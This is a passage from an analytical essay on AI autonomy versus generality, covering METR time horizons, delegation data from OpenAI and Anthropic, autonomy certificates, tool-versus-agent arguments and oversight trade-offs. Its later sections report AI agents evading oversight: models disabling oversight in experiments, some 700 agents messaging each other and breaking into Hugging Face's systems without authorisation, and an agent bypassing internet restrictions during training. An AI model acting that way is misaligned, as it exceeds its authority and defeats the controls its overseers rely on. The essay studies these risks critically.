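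A general system in narrow use can also have more or less autonomy. The safety team could connect a general model to the incoming reports with a fixed instruction to flag possible liver damage. The use would be narrow either way, but the model would have a fair amount of autonomy if it ran all night and sent its flags to the team in the morning, and hardly any if somebody checked each flag before it went on to the next report.

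Other scales also mix the two dimensions. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) grades legal AI from 0 to 6. At Level 4, a system works autonomously in one area of law, such as tenancy disputes. At Level 5, it does so in every area, which makes it broader but no more autonomous in any particular case. Level 6 is for superhuman performance. A move up the scale can therefore mean more autonomy, broader scope or better performance, and the level alone doesn't show which.

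*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes a stronger connection. On its scale, a system at the third level of autonomy can count as AGI, because so much autonomy requires a high degree of intelligence. The autopilot shows that autonomy doesn't always require this. But the claim is more plausible for jobs in which anything might happen, which gives the ladder some support.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes four levels of autonomy. A system at the second-highest level works almost without help in normal conditions, while one at the highest level does so in all conditions, including errors and unexpected events. An autopilot is at the second-highest level. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The surprised pilots had to take over and lost control of the aircraft,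 and all 228 people on board died.

A system that never had to hand back control would need broad ability to deal with whatever went wrong. The agent doing the drug review needs it too, because it may come across a report in an unfamiliar language, a damaged data file or two trials that define liver damage differently. If it could do only one of the relevant tasks, it would have to ask for help so often that the team would effectively be doing the review itself. For varied work like this, broad ability does have to come before much autonomy.

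Interactive use is harder to place in the order, because autonomous use does not always have to wait for it. Morris and colleagues think that collaborators, experts and agents all need to know when to ask for help and to understand the people they work with. That seems right for the drug review, whose goal is vague enough that a wrong guess about what the team wants could waste all five days. But some jobs come with a complete goal and a way to check the answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote and tested about 1,000 programs for each olympiad problem without anyone correcting it along the way, so it did not need to be good at collaborating.

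Companies don't have to move along the sequence as a whole either. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) divides organisations' adoption of AI into augmentation, automation and reconstruction, and notes that one organisation can be at several stages at once. In augmentation, which covers both narrow and broad use, people get help with separate tasks but still decide the order of the tasks and make the final judgement. In reconstruction, the organisation changes how it works. For example, the safety team might stop collecting reports for an annual review and instead have a system send each patient follow-up questions on the day a report arrives. This could improve the evidence more than a faster review would, without the AI becoming any broader or more autonomous.

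### What "autonomous" leaves out

An agent's autonomy is also a poor guide to how much it can do. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. An agent that can browse the web, run programs and edit files, but asks for the user's opinion before every action, has more agency and less autonomy. In the drug review, an unsupervised agent that can only read the reports could reach a wrong conclusion, while one that can also edit them could damage the evidence everyone else relies on.

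*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions. The others are how a system interacts with its surroundings, how it learns, how it pursues goals, and whether its memory and intentions stay consistent over time. Consistency matters a great deal in long jobs. If our agent counts mild enzyme changes as liver damage on Monday but not on Thursday, its report will mix two definitions, even if each day's work is correct by itself.

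The word "agent" is therefore a poor guide to how a system will behave. Lassiter and Bent compare OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to accomplish tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A model that chose its own tools but checked with the user every five minutes would easily fit Anthropic's definition but might not fit OpenAI's.

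Users can't always tell which kind of use they are starting. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they did not know how much it would do in response. Our pharmacologist has the same problem if she types "deal with the duplicates". She may expect a list to review, as she would get from a chatbot, and find instead that the agent has deleted 45 reports.

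## How much work do AI systems now do on their own?

An AI agent can do a job unsupervised only if it is able to do the job and somebody lets it. Researchers study ability with tests and permission with records of real work, and the results differ a good deal. In tests, the strongest agents complete about half of the software jobs that would take a skilled person a week. At OpenAI, agents working alone still fail at more than half of the research jobs that would take a person two to four hours.

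### Time horizons

METR's best-known test result is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and reported a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 at a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays experienced professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR's staff check for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and fit a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

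P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

- P is the chance that the agent completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has an h of eight hours and a k of 1. On an eight-hour task, t / h is 1, so P is 50%. On a two-hour task, t / h is 1/4 and P is 80%, and on a 32-hour task P is 20%. The agent therefore has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. The 50% horizon is more useful to someone who can easily recognise and discard a failure. Someone who plans to use the result unchecked would want a success rate well above 80%.

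The difference is large for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and 4 hours according to the technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If we take 16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes as exact, making a task about five times shorter multiplies the odds of success by four. Extrapolating roughly from there gives a 94% chance of success on a 36-minute task and 98% on a seven-minute one. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

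A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each fix exposes another fault, so whoever continues the work has to know what has already failed.

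### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. As agents improve, fewer of the existing tasks are hard enough. If only five tasks in a test are longer than 16 hours, one extra success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points and can move the estimated horizon by many hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. The figure for Mythos is therefore better read as a minimum.

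METR published a new version in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about one working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that growth has not slowed since METR's original study, which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

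The update also included work that is harder to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent may therefore be able to do the equivalent of a week's work on a well-defined program and still be a poor choice for deciding which program to write.

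### How errors accumulate

An agent with 99% reliability per step has only a 37% chance of getting 100 independent steps right. Raising that chance to 50% would require 99.3% reliability per step, and raising it to 80% would require 99.8%. Small gains in reliability can therefore allow much longer jobs. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the agent can do 200 steps with the same 37% chance of avoiding mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the agents of the time, which often had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for a single step.

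Real errors are not independent, however. If an agent failed at random at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Mythos that would be at least five hours, but both published figures for its 80% horizon are lower. One likely reason is that tasks that take people the same time are not equally hard for a machine. METR found that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

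Trying again would not fix many of these failures. GPT-5 would have failed all six attempts on about a third of the tasks. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would fail only about 2% of the time. An employer would do better to learn which jobs an agent can do than to rely on its average success rate.

Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten, only 0.1% of steps end up wrong, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to about 90%. Mistakes are easiest to fix when they have a visible effect, such as crashing a program. In the drug review, the agent got no error message when it wrongly excluded patients who had no blood test, so it had no obvious reason to recheck its work.

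### Real tasks at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers may intervene because they have changed their minds about what they want, not only because the agent is stuck. Either way, many of these successes were closer to interactive than autonomous use.

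According to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the rate at which agents succeeded alone rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied greatly with the type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the update.

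| Type of work | Success rate of agents working alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

All these figures are OpenAI's own estimates. For the September post, the company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers tend to give better agents harder work. If so, the figures could understate the improvement. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

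Agents manage half of METR's week-long tasks but fewer than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour ones. Part of the gap comes from whose hours are counted. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A job that takes a newcomer 40 hours might take that expert four, so a week-long METR task and a half-day OpenAI task could be equally difficult.

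METR's main tasks also come with full instructions and a clear test of success, whereas a colleague's request may leave out much of what the agent needs to know. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring, which can pass a program that is too badly organised to maintain.

Naam thinks that the usual charts badly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure for impossible requests and faulty tools. By his calculation, the task lengths implied by a general index of AI capabilities are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Those longer figures are extrapolations rather than METR measurements, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution. But he is right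 that a manager cannot use METR's chart to decide how long an agent can safely work unsupervised.

OpenAI's researchers delegate a lot of work to agents despite these failure rates. The Russian report gives 5.7 "agent-workdays" per researcher per day, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to this figure as one that solves the problem. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. High-level planning made up very little of what agents produced in OpenAI's September data, and staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

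### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels near the top.

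| Level | Who does the work? | Closest kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Interactive |
| AL4 | AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises | Autonomous, with supervision |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution | Fully autonomous |

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, which corresponds to AL4. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Mint reports that the AL4 share was less than 1% in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March, so the increase was steep by either account. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, which it rated using its own models. Outsiders cannot easily check how a model decided that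 Claude had led a piece of work instead of collaborating on it.

OpenAI's finding about interventions is compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because Anthropic estimates a share of all its research work, while OpenAI counts interventions in successful tasks of a certain length. A task can belong in both groups if Claude does most of it and a supervisor corrects one mistake.

"Supervision" also covers a wide range of arrangements. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. Nobody could have read everything they did, and software screened each action before it went ahead. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person. Engineers may also follow their own agents closely, but these figures do not measure how often they do.

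An outside assessment by METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and interviewing its employees, is somewhat more cautious. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Much of this is hard to verify because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

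Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, they said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive as normal. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), speaking for himself and not METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that code is as good and concise as before, and notes that coding is only part of the job.

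When an agent writes code quickly, checking that code can become the slowest step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one to review. If an agent writes it in half an hour, the total falls from five hours to an hour and a half, two-thirds of it review. A faster agent could save at most another half hour. Saving more would require people to review less or let another system do the reviewing.

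### Delegation outside the laboratories

AI laboratories are unusual workplaces because their staff know the models well and have plenty of computing power. Some of the evidence about other users comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that divides the use of Claude into augmentation, where Claude and a person work together, and automation, where Claude performs the task directly. In the first report, 57% of use was augmentation and 43% was automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

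By September 2025, Anthropic classed about half of the conversations on its Claude.ai website as automation, compared with 77% of the use by businesses that connected their own software to the model. In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) again found that businesses' software mostly automated tasks, while augmentation made up just over half of conversations on the website.

The 77% does not measure autonomous use, because it also counts narrow use. If a company's software sends Claude a message and asks whether it is a complaint, Claude performs the task directly, but the task is one fixed step in a process that people designed. A person who asks for a translation and leaves without replying has also delegated a task, but one that takes a few seconds. The report on the November data also estimates how much autonomy users gave Claude, which is closer to a measure of autonomous use. Anthropic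 obtained this estimate by asking Claude about anonymised transcripts, so it depends on the model's judgement of its own role.

Records of coding agents show more directly how long people let a system work alone. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, sanand0's summary of an earlier study of Anthropic's staff, reports that the average number of consecutive actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. An action can be as small as opening a file, so 21 of them may take only a few minutes. The summary also reports that 27% of Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Some delegated work, such as fixing a minor annoyance in a program, therefore replaces no human labour.

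Some delegated jobs are much larger, such as rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, in the programming language Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Anthropic owns Bun, so this is also evidence from an interested party.

A conversion like this is unusually well suited to agents, even when it is large. Nobody has to write a full description of the goal, because the new program should do what the old one does. Developers can give both versions the same input, and an agent can use any difference in the results to find its mistake. They can also divide much of the program into parts for several agents to convert at once. An entirely new product would have no old version to compare it with, and people would have to make many more decisions about what it should do.

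## Should more capable systems be given more autonomy?

An agent that can rewrite a large program could also release the new version to customers without asking anyone, but its owners may have good reasons not to let it. As Morris and colleagues argue, capability makes autonomy possible without requiring it, and a company may give an agent more freedom in some jobs than in others.

Morris and colleagues link each level of autonomy to its own risks. People who use AI as a tool may lose skills, and people who consult it may trust it too much. An AI that leads the work could put many people out of a job, and a fully autonomous one could pursue the wrong goals or help to concentrate power. Limiting autonomy therefore avoids only some of these risks.

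Feng and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action while a much weaker one does a simple job alone. A developer who wants an agent to ask before spending money can write that into its instructions, but this fails if the agent doesn't follow them. The developer can instead make the payment software wait until a person clicks a button, which works even if the agent ignores its instructions, unless it finds another way to pay.

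### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues want an outside body to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. The body could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation such as METR, or a company. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body then runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the developer receives a digital certificate that other developers and other agents can read.

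Each certificate covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. Suppose a drug company's agent has a certificate for reading side-effect reports and consulting a pharmacologist about which ones to exclude. If the company later lets the agent edit the reports, the developer has to renew the certificate, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

It is hard to prove that an agent will never exceed its permitted level of autonomy, because tests cover only a sample of situations. Suppose an agent asks for permission in all 500 test cases that require it. By the statistical rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If it meets 10,000 such cases a year at work, it could act without permission as many as 60 times. This estimate holds only if the agent behaves the same way at work as in tests.

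A certificate also measures how independently an agent can act, not how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a simple approval first. If users readily give that approval, the two agents pose similar risks. To judge the danger, a regulator would also need to know what each agent can access and how carefully people check its requests.

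### Tool AI and the case for agents

The idea of keeping a powerful AI from acting at all is older than today's agents. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Holden Karnofsky was then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. The driver can ignore it or change the settings. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result by driving the car. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in most software, and that a tool would have no reason to trick its user. He expected a general AI that worked as a tool to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

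The forum post *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. If the AI were a tool, it would show a person both plans, and the person could reject the first.

Most bad plans are harder to spot. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that an advanced AI would be most useful for big, complicated plans, which people might follow without really understanding them. In the drug review, for example, a busy pharmacologist could easily have approved the plan to exclude patients without blood tests.

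Another commenter, a system administrator, described how tools become agents in ordinary computing. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without causing damage took long experience and many errors, and the programs still produced surprises.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will make it hard to resist giving AI systems more autonomy. People usually want a result, such as reaching a destination or making a profit on a trade, more than advice about how to get it. A company whose software acts immediately can therefore beat one whose software waits for an employee.

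Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose what to learn from and how long to spend on each problem. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees. A system that chooses its own test temperatures can start at 512 and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs only ten tests to find the melting point to within a degree. A system that learns from randomly chosen temperatures would need about 2,000 tests, on average, to do the same. AlphaGo benefited in a similar way. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself and trying positions that the human games never reached.

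An agent can also limit itself to answering questions. Branwen concludes that the best agent will always do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

The argument about learning is convincing, but Branwen's idea of an action is very broad. It includes choosing which part of a picture to examine or which move to make in a practice game, neither of which affects anyone. A chemist could approve the ten melting tests in a minute, or let the system run them in a closed oven. A system can therefore have much of the freedom that helps it learn without being able to send emails or spend money. Comparing the best agent with the best tool also leaves out the harm each could do, and an agent has more ways to do harm.

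### When is human approval worth having?

Branwen's economic argument depends on how much of the total time people take up. If that share is h, removing them can make the work at most 1 / (1 − h) times as fast. If people take up 1% of the time, the work could go about 1% faster. At 50% it could go twice as fast, and at 90% it could go ten times as fast.

A committee might spend an afternoon deciding whether to approve a drug target that will take ten years to investigate, so removing the committee would save almost no time. But a share-trading program may need to act within a thousandth of a second, and having a person spend two seconds reading each order would make trading about 2,000 times slower.

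Speed has to be weighed against mistakes. Checking an action is worth the cost if:

p × c × L > r

- p is the chance that the agent makes a mistake.
- c is the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches.
- L is the loss from a mistake that nobody catches.
- r is the cost of the review.

The figures below are invented.

| Action | p | c | L | Expected saving from review | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
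| Giving a customer a $20 refund | 1% | 80% | $20 | $0.16 | $1 |
| Deleting old customer records | 0.1% | 80% | $5 million | $4,000 | $50 |

The company should let the agent give refunds without review but should review each deletion of records before it happens, even though the agent is ten times less likely to make a mistake with the records. If a better agent made a tenth as many mistakes, reviewing a deletion would still save $400 on average. Review would be worthwhile until the agent made fewer than one mistake in 80,000 deletions. Greater capability is therefore a reason for more autonomy, but how much more depends on what a mistake would cost.

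The reviewer's performance matters too. If a bored employee catches only 1% of the original agent's mistakes, the expected saving on each deletion falls from $4,000 to $50, which barely covers the cost of the review. People can also make the result worse. Branwen describes how players in "advanced chess", where people team up with chess programs, once added a lot by choosing among the moves their programs suggested. From about 2007, as the programs improved, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, decided more and more games.

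Branwen suspects that airline pilots may not make flying safer either, because most accidents now involve human error. But accident records leave out many of the flights that pilots saved. If a pilot notices a faulty instrument and lands normally, there is no accident to count. We would need to know how often this happens before concluding that flying would be safer without pilots.

The formula also leaves out losses to anyone but the company. A company that counts only its own costs may remove a check that protects its customers or the public. Some harms, such as deaths, are also hard to express in dollars, so a review can be worth requiring even if it is expensive.

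People can also keep control of a system by setting automatic limits on it instead of approving each action. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Nobody could have approved each order in time, but an automatic limit on the firm's losses could have stopped the trading much earlier. People can take their time setting such a limit in advance, and software can then enforce it as fast as another program trades.

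### Proposals to stop short of full autonomy

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to build a very capable AI that has no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues call it a "Scientist AI". One part would produce theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. To avoid overconfidence, the system would give each answer a probability that reflects how much the theories disagree. The Scientist AI would be designed only to describe the world accurately, whereas Karnofsky's tool looks for the action that best achieves a goal and leaves a person to carry it out.

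It could also act as a check on agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. The limit would have to be very strict for an agent that acts often. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 per action, an agent that took 1,000 actions at that limit, with independent risks, would have about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once.

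Branwen's argument still partly applies to a Scientist AI. Somebody could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, have other software carry out the answer, and then ask again. This loop would make it part of an agent, much as someone could build an agent by chaining together Drexler's proposed bounded services. Its safety would therefore depend partly on who could use it and what they could connect to it.

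In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people should not build systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. *Engineering the future*, in the essay's online edition, gives examples of less worrying systems that have only one of these properties. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is extremely good at one game. Systems with two of the properties would be more useful but riskier, and Aguirre would allow them with careful management.

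Aguirre's opposition to AGI depends partly on how he defines it. Keep The Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines full AGI as a system that is autonomous and can do roughly all human intellectual work at or above expert level, while Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately. But Aguirre also wants caps on computing power, which would limit capability as well as autonomy. Those caps make sense if developers can easily add autonomy to a capable general model later.

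The systems Aguirre would allow must remain under "meaningful human control". People would make the important decisions, and any autonomous part would come with a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Ideally, the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger ones. However, a proof covers only what its assumptions describe. A program might be proven to stop when someone presses the button, while a copy on another computer keeps running.

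Aguirre concedes that his approach would delay some cures. He argues that almost everyone will still benefit if people wait until they can build AGI safely, whereas a mistake made in a hurry could kill everyone. But about 60 million people die each year, so some 600 million, or about one in thirteen people alive today, would die during a ten-year delay. Nobody knows how many of them AGI could have saved. Aguirre's argument is strongest if the risk of catastrophe is substantial and waiting would reduce it a lot.

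In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and her coauthors at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, oppose only agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set by people. They collected claims about agents from research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under values such as safety, privacy and efficiency.

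Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control. For example, if developers write all the code an agent can run, they can stop it from contacting outsiders. Once the agent writes its own code, it may find a way to contact them that the developers did not foresee. This is a good reason to expect more risk, but the researchers did not measure how often the harms happen.

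Mitchell and colleagues also find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which fits poorly with their own analysis suggesting that more autonomous agents can be more helpful, and more efficient if they are accurate. They could still argue that the extra risk outweighs the extra benefit, but they would need some estimate of both.

Their definition is also less clear than it seems. In one table, they count any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, without mentioning limits. That would include many of the coding agents companies already use. But the definition in their main argument excludes an agent that writes code on a sealed computer.

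Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. The false warning came from narrow systems. The officers had time to check it, and a mistake could have started a nuclear war, so human judgement was well worth the delay.

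*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous AI as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent that writes unrestricted code to finish its user's project would be fully autonomous under Mitchell and colleagues' definition but not under this one, because the user set the objective.

Some of Adewumi and colleagues' best evidence against autonomy comes from experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly urged them to pursue a goal. The models were clearly capable of planning, but that did not ensure that they stayed under control. Adewumi and colleagues also show that reported AI incidents rose from fewer than 100 to more than 600 after the launch of ChatGPT. This evidence is much weaker, because far more people were using AI, journalists were paying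 more attention, and most chatbots of the time had little autonomy.

In response to the claim that people slow down progress, Adewumi and colleagues warn that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of value. That would be a real loss, but a patient waiting for a new treatment might reasonably care more about getting it sooner. Adewumi and colleagues also let developers in each field decide what responsible oversight means. Clicking to approve every action and doing a monthly audit could both qualify, although they allow a system very different amounts of autonomy.

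### The case for delegation

Sometimes a person can't respond in time. An implanted defibrillator detects a deadly heart rhythm and shocks the patient without waiting for approval, because the patient would probably be unconscious and the doctor might be miles away. The device sometimes gives an unnecessary shock, but for patients at high risk this is usually better than having no defibrillator.

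In other work, there is too much for people to check. Suppose a water company has 20,000 sensors that each report once a minute, which makes 28.8 million readings a day. An employee who checked one reading a second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so the company would need 1,000 employees. It would never hire that many, so without automation most readings would go unchecked. Even an imperfect system that closes a valve when it detects a leak could prevent a lot of damage.

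Rules that require human approval can also become a formality, so that an organisation employs people to oversee a system but gets little human control over it. According to Branwen, the US Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and there were signs that heavy workloads were turning them into "rubberstamps".

Feng and colleagues are wary of agents that work with no user input, but they can imagine two situations that might justify them. In the first, the information is so complex that people would introduce mistakes. In the second, the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world.

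These examples support delegation within limits. Doctors choose the conditions under which a defibrillator gives a shock, and the device can't do anything else. Listing the permitted actions in advance is much harder for an agent investigating a drug for five days, because it may need to read websites and write its own programs. The company can still give it copies of the reports instead of the originals, cap its spending, and require approval before it sends anything outside the company. Within those limits, the agent would be free to choose its method, and most of its mistakes would be reversible.

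### Agents outside their limits in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for computer-security skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper. The agents were not authorised to enter another company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they had been exchanging messages. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

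In September 2026, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

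These events are strong evidence that an agent can be good at a job and still unfit to do it unsupervised. The agents that entered Hugging Face had the skill to work without help, but they used it in a way nobody had approved. OpenAI's limits also failed in practice, so a certificate listing only the intended limits would have been misleading. OpenAI shelved the model, treating reliably staying within limits as a separate requirement from ability, as Morris and colleagues' distinction between capability and autonomy would suggest.

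The events are much weaker evidence about generality. The July agents were doing one kind of work, computer security, and there was no comparison group of narrow systems with the same freedom. Broad knowledge may have helped the agents find a way in, but we can't tell how much. Narrow programs can also enter systems without permission. In 1988, a graduate student released a small program that could do almost nothing except copy itself from one computer to another, and it disrupted thousands of machines across the early internet.

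The July incident is also a poor guide to how often agents break rules in ordinary jobs. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could break into computers, so they had the skills and a reason to look for weaknesses. An agent that reviews drug reports may be much less likely to attack another company, though it could still exceed its authority less dramatically.

OpenAI continued to work on stronger models after the shelved release. By November, ARC Prize was listing results for GPT-6.2, but its ARC-AGI-3 games do not test whether a model would stay within its authority when breaking a rule would help it reach a goal.
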